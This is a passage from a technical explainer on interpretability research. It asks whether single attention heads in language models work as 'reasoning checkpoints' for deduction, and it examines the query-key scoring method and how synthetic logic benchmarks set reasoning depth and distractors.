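# Attention heads as internal checkpoints for multi-step deduction

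## What an attention head computes and what a checkpoint would have to do

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A large transformer contains hundreds or thousands of attention heads, which are small units that work in parallel and carry information from one place in the text to another. Researchers have searched models for heads with recognisable functions. In research on deduction, they look for a single head whose activity shows whether a proposed conclusion follows from a set of premises.

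Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025) reported such heads in models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters in *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, and called them "reasoning checkpoints". They scored each head by how well two of its internal vectors line up, one from the word "true" or "false" and one from the end of the proposed conclusion. Answers based on the best heads' scores were often more accurate than the models' own answers.

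Calling attention heads "internal checkpoints" is a strong claim. A road checkpoint stops traffic until someone has inspected the papers, whereas a signal that lets an outside observer tell good conclusions from bad ones need not stop anything. How far the evidence supports the claim depends on what a head computes and on what it means for a conclusion to follow from its premises.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

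A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the original transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the list had 512 entries; in large models it can have tens of thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The original transformer had six layers in each of its two halves, and GPT-3 has 96 in total. Each layer contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately.

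The heads and the MLP each compute something from the vector they receive and add the result to it rather than overwriting it. Each position in the text therefore has a running total, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into probabilities for the next token. If the prompt asks for "true" or "false", the model's answer is whichever word gets the higher probability.

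Heads are convenient to study because the final vector is the starting vector plus the output of every head and MLP. An experimenter can delete one head's output, run the rest of the network and see how the answer changes. But later layers respond to the altered total, so the answer can change more or less than the deleted output alone would suggest.

### One head, step by step

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters a layer. A head multiplies it by three matrices that the model learned in training:

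$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The query $q_i$ stands for what position $i$ looks for, the key $k_i$ for what it offers to be matched on, and the value $v_i$ for what it passes on. To find out how much position $i$ should take from position $j$, the head computes the dot product of query and key: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The head then turns these scores into attention weights, and the weights into an output:

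$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key, often 64 or 128, and $o_i$ is what the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$. The formula comes from Vaswani and colleagues. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives it position by position in much this way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores moderate. Dot products of longer vectors tend to be larger, and very large scores would give one token almost all the weight and make training difficult. Many models also alter queries and keys according to their positions before taking the dot product, a step the formula omits.

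For example, a head with $d = 4$ might read from three tokens whose keys have dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the query. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is a blend of the three tokens' values, with about two-thirds of the weight on the first. When one weight is close to 1, the output is nearly a copy of that token's value. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) base their account of "select-and-copy" heads on this limiting case in *Listening to the Wise Few*.

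A head's queries and keys determine where it reads from, while its values and output matrix $W_O$ determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable. This matters for deduction because a head might match the word "true" to exactly the right statements and still write nothing that the rest of the network responds to. The 2025 score uses only queries and keys, and Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues list the values and the output matrix among the things they did not examine.

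Both sums in the formula stop at position $i$, so a token can read only from itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this with a mask that sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. During training the model predicts each next token of a text from the ones before it, and a position that could read ahead would copy that token instead of predicting it. When the model generates text, the later tokens do not exist yet.

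When a prompt lists the premises before the proposed conclusion, the causal mask prevents the conclusion from influencing anything the model computes at the premises. The whole problem is available only at the end of the conclusion, so that position is a natural place to look for a verdict. Attention heads are a natural component to examine because an MLP processes one position at a time, and any inference that joins two sentences therefore needs at least one head to bring them together. The head doesn't necessarily perform the inference, since an MLP in a later layer may do that using the head's output.

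### What it means for a conclusion to follow

Consider three lines:

1. Mira is a glazier.
2. Every glazier is a guild member.
3. Every guild member pays dues.

All three lines are premises, statements the solver must accept as true. Lines 2 and 3 are also rules, since they allow the solver to infer one fact from another. This inference, called modus ponens, goes from "$a$ is an A" and "every A is a B" to "$a$ is a B". Applying it to lines 1 and 2 gives "Mira is a guild member", and applying it to that result and line 3 gives "Mira pays dues". The premises entail this conclusion, meaning that it is true in every situation where they are all true.

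Reasoning depth is the number of successive rule applications, or hops, needed to reach a conclusion, here two. It is different from the number of layers in the network, and no fixed number of layers corresponds to a hop. The intermediate result, "Mira is a guild member", is not in the prompt, so a solver has to derive it. A distractor is a statement that helps neither to derive the conclusion nor to refute it, such as "Every apprentice owns a ladder" or "Mira is a cyclist". The second is perhaps more tempting because it mentions Mira. Synthetic benchmarks make the problem harder by lengthening the chain and adding distractors.

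The word "invalid" covers at least four kinds of wrong conclusion. One is a conclusion that the premises contradict, such as "Mira does not pay dues" when they entail that she does. Another is a conclusion that the premises leave undetermined, such as "Mira is over forty". Both make the argument logically invalid, but a solver has to detect the first by proving the opposite and the second by establishing that no proof exists either way. Work on natural language inference, including *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), separates the two by using the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral. A test that accepts only "true" and "false" usually leaves out the neutral cases, so doing well on such a test doesn't show that a head can recognise them.

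A conclusion can follow logically from its premises and still be false in the world. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) gives the example "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats". The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises if canines exist. In the paper's opposite example, "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines", the conclusion is true but does not follow. Models confuse validity with truth. When asked for a verdict without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct correctly judged every valid syllogism with a true conclusion in the test set, but only 61% of the valid ones with a false conclusion. A head that tracked only whether conclusions are true in the world would look like a validity detector wherever truth and validity coincide.

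Finally, a step in a proof can break a rule of inference even when its conclusion follows from the premises. Suppose someone derives "Mira pays dues" from the three lines and then writes, "Every guild member pays dues, so Mira is a guild member." That step is a fallacy, since people outside the guild may also pay dues, but lines 1 and 2 do entail its conclusion. Success at judging whether a statement follows from the premises is therefore weak evidence of success at judging whether a particular step is sound.

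### Readable, used, or a gate

The weakest claim that "checkpoint" could express is that the verdict is *readable*, meaning that some measurement of a head's activity separates conclusions that follow from conclusions that do not. The evidence for this is accuracy on questions that were not used to choose the head. Separate questions are needed because a large model has so many heads that some can score well by luck. If 1,000 heads guessed independently on 600 true-or-false questions, the luckiest would get about 57% right. The questions must also rule out shortcuts, such as a "not" that appears more often in false statements than in true ones. Researchers often read information out of a network with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the network's activity, and Ferrando and colleagues point to the difficulty of distinguishing what the network encodes from what the probe has learned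 by itself. A score that only compares two existing vectors leaves much less room for such learning, though picking the best head is still a form of fitting.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the verdict, so that its answer depends on the activity in question. Being able to read the verdict from that activity does not establish this. Geiger and colleagues construct a small network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output. The same thing happens in trained networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could recover the count from the tokens covering the objects, but replacing those tokens' activity no longer changed the model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a language model that verifies factual statements. It broke the model's activity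 into many separate features and ranked them twice, by how heavily a probe relied on them and by how strongly a small change to each would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Many features that the probe relied on had little effect on the answer, while a smaller set mattered to both the probe and the answer.

Conversely, the counting study also found that replacing the activity of tokens in the middle layers could flip the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. A causal effect on the answer therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe can recover the relevant information, and a head with an unremarkable score may still matter to the deduction.

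To show that the model uses what a head carries, an experimenter has to intervene. Ablation removes a head's contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average, and measures what the model loses. It can overstate the head's role, because zeroing may push the network into a state that never occurs in normal running and so do damage that has little to do with the head's function. It can also understate that role, because of the "self-repair" that Ferrando and colleagues describe, in which later components make up for the loss. Activation patching is a more specific test. The experimenter runs the model on the three lines about Mira and again with line 3 changed to "No guild member pays dues", then transplants one head's activity from the second run into the first. If the answer to "Mira pays dues" moves from "true" towards "false", the answer depends on something the head carries. That might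 be only the word "No", so the test needs several pairs of prompts that reverse the verdict in different ways. Even then, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

The strongest claim is that the head is literally a checkpoint, a *gate* that tests each step before the model takes the next. Evidence for a gate has to concern the intermediate steps, and Geiger and colleagues show how to design such an experiment. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one location inside it holds the sum of the first two. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. If we replace the activity at that location with its activity from a run on 4, 5 and 6, and the hypothesis is right, the output must become 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A match across all pairs of inputs shows both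 what the location holds and how the network uses it.

For Mira, the corresponding location would have to hold a verdict on the hop to "Mira is a guild member" before the second hop takes place. Within one pass through the network, "before" means in a lower layer; in reasoning that the model writes out, it can also mean between one sentence and the next. Changing the verdict would then have to stop the second hop or allow it. Removing a head that merely delivers the intermediate result will also halt the deduction, because the second hop then lacks its input. To distinguish a checkpoint from a head that only delivers the result, the experimenter must leave "guild member" in place and alter only the signal about whether that result was soundly reached. The score in the 2025 study gives one verdict per question, on the final statement, so even perfect accuracy at a depth of five could not show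 that anything had tested the four intermediate results.

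## How synthetic benchmarks set reasoning depth, distractors and correct answers

The 2025 study of "reasoning checkpoints" scored attention heads mainly on synthetic questions, which a program generates from a logical structure. The program sets the number of hops and distractors, and it builds the proof before the question, so the correct answer is known in advance. However, such programs leave regularities in the text, and a model or head that responds to them can score well without following any hops.

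### From invented categories to a question

The study's main benchmark descends from PrOntoQA (Proof and Ontology-Generated Question-Answering), which Saparov and He (2022) introduced in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. Their generator starts with an ontology, a hierarchy of three to ten categories. Each category is a subtype of the next ("cats are carnivores") and can also have a property ("carnivores are not herbivorous"). The generator then picks a starting category at random, puts a named individual in it ("Fae is a cat") and walks up the hierarchy, applying modus ponens once at each step. The walk ends at a category or a property when it reaches the target number of steps.

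A simple grammar turns the whole hierarchy into English sentences, including the parts the proof doesn't need. The end of the walk becomes a true-or-false query. The generator negates the query half the time, which makes "false" the correct answer.

Most PrOntoQA questions use nonsense names such as "wumpus", because a model could answer questions about real categories from memory. Saparov and He tested both kinds of name on InstructGPT, a 2022 version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. Its accuracy did not fall between three and five hops when the categories were real and correctly related, but with nonsense names it fell to chance at five hops if the rules came in the reverse of proof order. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *QMFOL* that subject matter still affects accuracy. They gave the same logical structures four different subject matters. With its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek-V3.2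 answered 96.67% of questions correctly when the premises were about a university and 77.92% when they were about mathematics. They traced the gap to facts about numbers that the model supplied from outside the premises.

PrOntoQA uses only modus ponens. Its successor, *PrOntoQA-OOD* (Saparov, Pang and colleagues, 2023), covers a complete set of deduction rules and proofs that combine them, according to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025). "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning test examples that differ in kind from those a model has seen. The additional rules introduce or eliminate "and", introduce or eliminate "or", and prove a statement by contradiction. Users of the generator set the minimum and maximum number of hops, the sentence order and whether the categories are invented. The model must prove a given conclusion, but Tulchinskii and colleagues converted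 this task into a true-or-false question.

### The Polly prompt, worked by hand

One of their prompts ends with the statement "Polly is opaque". In proof order and slightly reworded, the premises that matter are:

1. Polly is an impus.
2. Every impus is a shumpus.
3. Every shumpus is a numpus.
4. Every numpus is a zumpus.
5. No zumpus is opaque.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that Polly is a shumpus. Premise 3 then implies that she is a numpus, premise 4 that she is a zumpus, and premise 5 that "Polly is not opaque". This deduction applies four rules, so the reasoning depth is four. The premises therefore refute the statement.

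Yet the printed prompt ends with "true", which is an error only if the word is meant as the correct label. It is presumably just a candidate answer, because Tulchinskii and colleagues define each input as a context, a statement and a candidate answer, and they score "true" and "false" in turn. The figure is still easy to misread because their sample prompts for two other benchmarks both end with the correct answer.

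The premises in the prompt are also out of order. The rule for the third hop comes first, followed by the rule for the fourth, and Polly does not appear until the sixth sentence. Since a token can attend only to earlier tokens, a model cannot apply any of the rules to Polly before that point.

The prompt's other two premises, that every jompus is opaque and that Polly is a yumpus, are distractors. The first can't be used because no premise implies that Polly is a jompus, and the second can't because no rule applies to yumpuses.

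### What each kind of distractor rules out

The sentence about opaque jompuses is a distractor, added to block a shortcut. When Saparov and He generated questions without distractors, InstructGPT predicted the label almost perfectly. They attributed this to a flaw in the questions. Exactly one rule in each prompt mentioned the property in the query, so a solver could find that rule, check it for a "not" and ignore everything else. To fix this, they created a new category outside the hierarchy, gave it the opposite property and inserted the sentence at a random place. The prompt then contains both "opaque" and "not opaque", so finding one of them is no longer enough to determine the label.

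The remedy seems to leave a weaker cue. The new category occurs in no other sentence, whereas the category that really carries the property also occurs elsewhere, usually in the rule that leads to it. In Polly's prompt, "jompus" appears once and "zumpus" twice. A solver could discard the property rule whose category appears nowhere else and take the answer from the other. This shortcut also works on both nonsense-name prompts that Saparov and He print in full in their appendix, and they do not report testing for it. Giving the new category some subtypes of its own would remove this cue.

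Another kind of distractor branches off the chain. In Saparov and He's example about Fae the cat, the rule that carnivores are not herbivorous reaches the goal, but carnivores are also mammals, and the rules continue from there to vertebrates and animals. PrOntoQA produces such branches automatically whenever the hierarchy continues past the end of the proof. They defeat a solver that simply applies whichever rule fits its latest result. InstructGPT had this weakness. In the five-hop questions with nonsense names, 93.2% of its written steps were valid under the rules in use. When a proof failed, the first departure from the correct path was most often a valid step in a useless direction. "Polly is a yumpus" is a much weaker distractor of this type because it only adds a second starting point from which no rule leads anywhere.

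Unconnected rules share no terms with the chain. They lengthen the prompt, but a solver can filter them out by looking only at sentences that share a word with something already relevant. *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (2023) uses a harder distractor, adding the premises of an entire second proof to the prompt. A solver that starts from those premises will reason correctly to a conclusion unrelated to the question, so the distractor measures the ability to look ahead. The corpus also includes near-copies of real rules, such as "if not A and B, then C" beside "if A and B, then C", which penalise a solver that just looks for the premise most similar to what it needs.

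How can a generator be sure that a distractor leaves the answer alone? Zheng and colleagues define a distractor rule for a set of premises $\mathcal{P}$ as a rule $r$ outside $\mathcal{P}$ that shares predicates with it and satisfies

$$\text{label}(C \mid \mathcal{P}) = \text{label}(C \mid \mathcal{P} \cup \{r\}) \quad \text{for any conclusion } C.$$

Taken literally, the definition is too strict. The rule $r$ is itself a possible conclusion, and adding it to the premises makes it provable, so only rules that were already provable would qualify. The definition works if $C$ ranges only over conclusions in the original vocabulary.

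One of the generator's two methods meets this weaker condition. It copies a real rule and replaces one predicate with a new one, turning "every large bird is noisy" into "every striped bird is noisy", where "striped" occurs nowhere else. Any situation in which the original premises are true also satisfies the new rule if nothing in it is striped. If the new predicate replaces "noisy" instead, the rule is true when that predicate applies to everything. Neither assumption changes any facts about birds, size or noise, so adding the rule does not make any new conclusion about them provable.

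Distractors in ordinary prose are not guaranteed to leave the correct answer unchanged. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) prompts a model to write a long, plausible document that stays on the problem's topic without changing its answer. Whether this works depends on how well the model follows the prompt.

Distractors can also help a model during training. *BoardgameQA* (2023) defines a distractor as any fact or rule that is absent from the proof and does not change the label. A few distractors barely lowered the accuracy of models tuned on the task, perhaps because they discouraged the models from learning spurious correlations. A larger number lowered accuracy substantially.

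### Depth without distractors

Tulchinskii and colleagues generated their questions of one to five hops by running the PrOntoQA-OOD scripts with distractors set to "none", so these questions may have the flaw that let InstructGPT guess the answers. They varied the number of distractors separately, in one-hop questions.

Suppose Polly's prompt lacked the sentence about jompuses. Only one rule would mention opacity, and there would be four possible combinations of rule and statement:

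| The only rule about opacity | Statement | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every zumpus is opaque | Polly is opaque | true |
| Every zumpus is opaque | Polly is not opaque | false |
| No zumpus is opaque | Polly is opaque | false |
| No zumpus is opaque | Polly is not opaque | true |

The answer is "true" exactly when the last rule and the statement both affirm the property or both deny it. Comparing them doesn't require working out whether Polly is a zumpus. This shortcut works as well at five hops as at one, because it uses only the last rule and the statement. It would therefore produce stable accuracy at increasing depth, which would ordinarily be evidence of multi-step reasoning.

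This argument applies Saparov and He's description of the original generator to the later one. The later generator's public instructions do not explain the distractor setting, so "none" may still leave a second mention of the property in place. When a proof combines several rules, the conclusion can be a compound statement, and the cue may be less clear. Tulchinskii and colleagues warn generally that head selection needs careful debiasing, but they report no baseline that compares only the rule's polarity with the statement's. Such a baseline would take little compute and would show how much of any accuracy at depth the polarity comparison leaves unexplained.

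### Balanced answers and the missing third answer

They did remove simpler biases. They took equal numbers of affirmative and negative statements, and for each question they added a counterpart with the statement negated and the answer reversed, so all four rows of the table occur equally often. For example, "Polly is not opaque: true" has the counterpart "Polly is opaque: false". A solver that always answers "true" scores 50%, and so does one that answers "false" whenever the statement contains "not". Comparing the rule with the statement still gives 100%, because the added questions follow the same pattern.

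Balancing in this way also makes "false" mean refuted by the premises, because every false statement is the negation of a provable one. Undetermined statements such as "Polly is feisty" never appear. A solver can always answer correctly by deriving the one provable fact about Polly's opacity and comparing it with the statement.

Results from Zheng and colleagues show that the omission matters in practice. They label a conclusion True if the premises entail it, False if the premises refute it and Unknown otherwise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 98.0% of the True questions correctly, 67.5% of the False ones and 74.6% of the Unknown ones. GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off scored 77.1%, 11.9% and 92.0%, respectively. It answered "Unknown" to 87.7% of the False questions, so its 92.0% on the Unknown questions is due in good part to a general tendency to give that answer. A model can evidently do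 well on one label and poorly on another, and a two-label test hides this.

### ProofWriter, PARARULE Plus and Multi-LogiEval

ProofWriter, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), builds small worlds of facts and rules and supplies a proof with each answer. In a depth-two example from Ai2 (2020), the cow is big, anything big chases the dog, and if the cow chases the dog then it sees the rabbit, so "The cow sees the rabbit" is true. The proof doesn't use the other six facts or the third rule. The example has two derivable facts, while a question set with depths up to five can have as many as 21.

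ProofWriter has an open-world and a closed-world version, which label statements differently. "The cow is blue" cannot be derived from the example, so it is unknown in the open-world version and false in the closed-world version, where any statement that cannot be derived counts as false. "False" therefore covers both refuted and undetermined statements in the closed-world version, but only refuted ones in PrOntoQA-OOD with negated counterparts. A head could do well on one and fail on the other just because the labels differ.

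PARARULE Plus has true-or-false questions at fixed depths of two to five. A sample prompt at the easiest depth, in Tulchinskii and colleagues' appendix, describes four people in eleven facts and eight rules. The statement is "Harry is quiet", and its proof needs one fact (Harry is strong) and two rules (strong people are smart, and smart people are quiet). The other ten facts and six rules are distractors. None of the premises contains a negation, so they cannot refute a plain affirmative statement such as "Harry is dull". "False" can be the right answer to such a statement only under a closed-world convention.

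Multi-LogiEval covers more rules of inference and uses everyday content. One question is whether Michael catches fish, given that he uses a fishing rod and that people who use one catch fish. With such content, a model may again answer from plausibility instead of the premises. The first-order-logic part had only ten questions for each pattern of inference, with an uneven mix of answers, so Tulchinskii and colleagues used GPT-4o to write more. The expanded set has 100 questions for each pattern, half with the answer "yes" and half "no", for a total of 3,600 across depths one to four.

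Depth is not comparable across these benchmarks. Multi-LogiEval counts a hypothetical syllogism, which derives "if p then r" from "if p then q" and "if q then r", as a single step. In PrOntoQA, moving an individual from p to r takes two applications of modus ponens and counts as two hops. A drop in accuracy at "depth three" can therefore mean different things across benchmarks, even apart from differences in wording.

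### How whole models cope with longer chains and more distractors

Evidence that heads stay accurate on deeper chains is most interesting when the model's overall accuracy falls, but on long chains without distractors it falls surprisingly little. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested sixteen open-weight models on chains of 1 to 128 rules linking random symbols. At 128 steps, all seven instruction-tuned models, which answered briefly, got all 20 questions right, and the lowest score among the models that write out their reasoning was 70%. A second phase used four-step chains and added up to 128 irrelevant rules to the prompt as distractors. Most models stayed above 95%, but three dropped to 80% with 128 distractors, and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model dropped to 65% with 64.

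These scores are hard to interpret because the correct answer to every question in both phases was "True", so a program that always printed "True" would have scored 100%. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the design needs balanced labels, and the third phase shows why. In that phase, they added a premise that contradicted an intermediate step of a five-step chain and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. Gemma 3 27B, which had scored 100% on the longest chains and with the most distractors, scored zero on 320 questions, as it would have if it had always answered "True". The five smaller instruction-tuned models also scored zero, although some of them had made mistakes when there were many distractors, so those models had not answered "True" every time.

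In the third phase, the prompt didn't include an instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. Contradictory premises entail every statement in classical logic, so "True" is a defensible answer, and a score of zero doesn't prove that a model missed the contradiction. Together, the three phases provide little evidence about whether these models can follow a chain of 128 steps.

QMFOL, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, avoids the difficulty by making True, False and Unknown equally common, so that constant answers score about 33%. It has 2,880 questions with depths from 5 to 20 and up to 20 distractors. It also varies "width", the number of "and"s and "or"s in the rules. A language model puts each logical structure into English and then translates it back into logic, and an automated theorem prover checks that the label has survived. The researchers also inspected 50 questions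 by hand and found no inconsistencies. They shuffled the premises before testing. Accuracy fell for every model as distractors increased, but by very different amounts:

| Model | No distractors | 10 distractors | 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.65% | 98.61% | 98.78% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.09% | 97.40% | 96.35% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 92.36% | 90.97% | 89.76% |
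| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.22% | 92.19% | 87.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.94% | 78.99% | 76.56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 87.67% | 73.09% | 66.15% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 68.06% | 60.94% | 54.69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.74% | 61.98% | 50.35% |

A reasoning mode appears to protect against distractors. With distractors added, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost fewer than three percentage points with the mode on and more than 21 with it off. But in the example that Zheng and colleagues print, the model wrote numbered steps before its answer even with the mode off, so neither figure shows how well it would handle distractors if it had to answer immediately. In research on attention heads, models answer only "true" or "false" in a single pass.

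The extra length that distractors add to prompts does not explain the decline in accuracy. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, the model whose accuracy fell most. Twenty distractors added 603 tokens on average, but adding 600 tokens of placeholder text to the questions without distractors lowered accuracy only from 76.74% to 75.69%. The placeholder text was easy to recognise as filler, though, and the experiment cannot show whether the decline came from the distractors' connection to the real rules or simply from the presence of more rules. Using unconnected rules as filler would have separated these two explanations.

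The results from Islam and colleagues suggest that a distractor's connection to the chain matters. Their distractors shared no symbols with the chain, apart from two accidental overlaps in the third phase, and adding 128 of them lowered most models' scores only slightly. In QMFOL, every distractor shares a predicate with the real rules, and adding 20 of them lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 26 percentage points. The two experiments also differ in models, labels and rule structure, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, robustness to "five distractors" is hard to interpret without knowing what kind they were.

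Greater depth and width also lowered most models' accuracy in QMFOL. From the simplest setting (both at 5) to the hardest (both at 20), accuracy fell by 9% for Qwen3.5-27B and 13% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning on. It remained stable for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at high effort, so 20-step deductions of this type are no longer difficult for the strongest models when they can write out their work.

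Length lowers accuracy far more in a different kind of puzzle, used in *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025). Each puzzle gives 20 to 250 statements that change people's clothes, meals and other attributes, then asks about one person. A typical rule makes everyone in green socks listen to electronic music. The solver has to apply the statements in order, because each can change which later ones apply. GPT-5 solved every puzzle with 20 statements and 76% of those with 250. OpenAI's o3 fell from 99% to 68%, and the other twenty models all scored below 50% at 250 statements. Part of the decline came from a limit of 32,000 tokens on prompt and answer combined, which Gemini 2.5 Pro reached on 268 of the 350 puzzles with 250 statements.

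For most models, accuracy was lowest when between a quarter and a half of the statements affected the person in the question, and it rose towards either extreme. The design may be partly responsible. Because the total is fixed at 250 statements, more distractors mean a shorter chain. The number of statements that change the person goes from about 238 when 95% are relevant to about 12 when 5% are. Kaiser and colleagues present difficulty, length and distractor share as independent controls, but the number of relevant steps depends on both length and distractor share.

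All these results concern final answers. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, also compared each written step with the correct intermediate state. They used three tasks with 5 to 50 steps: transforming a small grid, updating seven variables, and tracking alliances and rivalries among ten agents. They modelled accuracy as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid N) = p^N,$$

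where $N$ is the number of steps and $p$ the probability of getting one step right given that the previous state was correct. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the variables task, $p$ was 0.987. The formula then predicts 52% at 50 steps, and the model actually achieved 55%. On alliances and rivalries its $p$ was 0.863, and predicted accuracy drops to one half after only $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.863 \approx 4.7$ steps. Small differences in reliability per step thus become large differences at depth. The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Chapra and colleagues point out that they are not, since a wrong state carries over into everything after it.

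Across the benchmark, 14.5% of correct final answers followed at least one wrong intermediate state. The rate was highest on alliances and rivalries, at 56% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both percentages are based on few cases, because Claude answered only about 25 of that task's 400 questions correctly and Gemini about 13. The researchers examined 20 deviations from the expected steps to see whether any were valid alternative routes, and found that none were. The five models are old by late-2026 standards, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

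## Reading a true-or-false verdict from a single head

To read a head's verdict on a benchmark question, Tulchinskii and colleagues use a prompt with four parts: an instruction to decide whether a statement is true or false, a line of premises headed CONTEXT, the proposed conclusion headed STATEMENT, and a line headed ANSWER that ends with "true" or "false". The line break directly after the statement supplies a key, and the answer word supplies a query. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the QK-score (query-key score) of a candidate answer $a$ is the dot product of the two:

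$$S^{(l,h)}(a) = q_a^{(l,h)} \cdot k_s^{(l,h)}$$

Here $k_s$ is the key at the end of the statement and $a$ is either "true" or "false". The head's verdict is whichever word scores higher. On Multi-LogiEval, the words are "yes" and "no". The model's weights stay frozen, and the score has no parameters to train.

The line break comes late enough to draw on the whole problem. *Think, Align, Select*, by Obozov, Tulchinskii and colleagues, applies the score to answers that follow written reasoning. It argues that such tokens "collect" the meaning of the preceding text and have no meaning of their own.

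Vectors with two entries are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the key at the end of the statement is (1.2, −0.4), the query for "true" is (0.9, 0.5) and the query for "false" is (0.4, 0.8). Then

$$S(\text{true}) = 0.9 \times 1.2 + 0.5 \times (-0.4) = 0.88$$

$$S(\text{false}) = 0.4 \times 1.2 + 0.8 \times (-0.4) = 0.16$$

and the verdict is "true". If a different statement produced the key (−0.3, 1.1) and the queries stayed the same, the scores would be 0.28 and 0.76, and the verdict would be "false".

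### One pass, two candidate answers

Tulchinskii and colleagues say the method needs a single forward pass, which yields the queries and keys of all heads, whereas ablation needs a new pass for every head removed. But a prompt that ends with "true" contains no query for "false", and they do not explain how they obtain the second query.

The obvious way is to run the prompt twice and change only the last word. Because of the causal mask, the model's computations for everything before that word are identical in both runs, including the key. The model can therefore process the shared text once, store the results and add each answer word separately as a one-token continuation. Putting both words in one prompt would be worse, since the later word could attend to the earlier one. This method takes little more compute than a single pass, so describing it as one is fair, if a little loose.

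The score takes its two queries from the words "true" and "false", but neither word is in the text when the model chooses its answer. The model predicts the answer from the last token of the prompt, normally the colon after "ANSWER", so it cannot have used those queries. The key already exists at that point, and the head also has a query at the colon that may respond to the same information, but the score does not measure that response. High accuracy therefore shows that the verdict is readable, but not whether the model uses it.

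### How the score differs from attention

The score also omits two steps that turn queries and keys into attention. One is rotary position embedding (RoPE), which the Llama and Qwen models use to tell a head how far apart two tokens are. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, then

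$$(R_i\, q_i) \cdot (R_j\, k_j) = q_i \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k_j),$$

so the result depends only on the distance between the tokens. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, points out that rotation brings in positional information that is not in the residual stream. The QK-score uses the unrotated vectors. It is what the dot product would be if the distance were zero.

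Rotation can change the verdict. In the first example, a relative rotation of 90° anticlockwise changes the key from (1.2, −0.4) to (0.4, 1.2). The scores become 0.96 for "true" and 1.12 for "false", so the verdict flips.

Tulchinskii and colleagues leave out RoPE to isolate the match in meaning between statement and answer. This reason is stronger for multiple-choice questions, where the options are at different distances from the end of the prompt and rotation might favour one for its position. "True" and "false" occupy the same place, so neither has a positional advantage to remove. Unrotated vectors also still carry some positional information, because attention in lower layers has already used it.

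Matching by content can still account for most of a head's behavior. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) examined a head that attends from a closing bracket to the matching opening one, in a model where RoPE rotates only 64 of the 256 entries in each query and key. The head attended most strongly to the correct bracket in 17.57% of cases. This fell to 15.27% with only the unrotated entries and to 0.041% with only the rotated ones. However, Llama and Qwen2.5 models rotate every entry, so they never compute the unrotated dot product between two different positions.

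The other omitted step is the softmax, which makes each token's attention weights add up to 1. The words "true" and "false" have different queries, and the softmax normalizes each query's scores separately, so the word with the higher QK-score doesn't necessarily attend more to the statement. Suppose the head in the first example could read from just one other token, with key (2, −1), and ignore rotation. The word "true" would give the end of the statement 43% of its attention, and "false" would give it 53%, although "true" has the higher QK-score.

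### The verdict as a linear readout

Tulchinskii and colleagues do not take the algebra further, but subtracting one score from the other shows what the verdict depends on:

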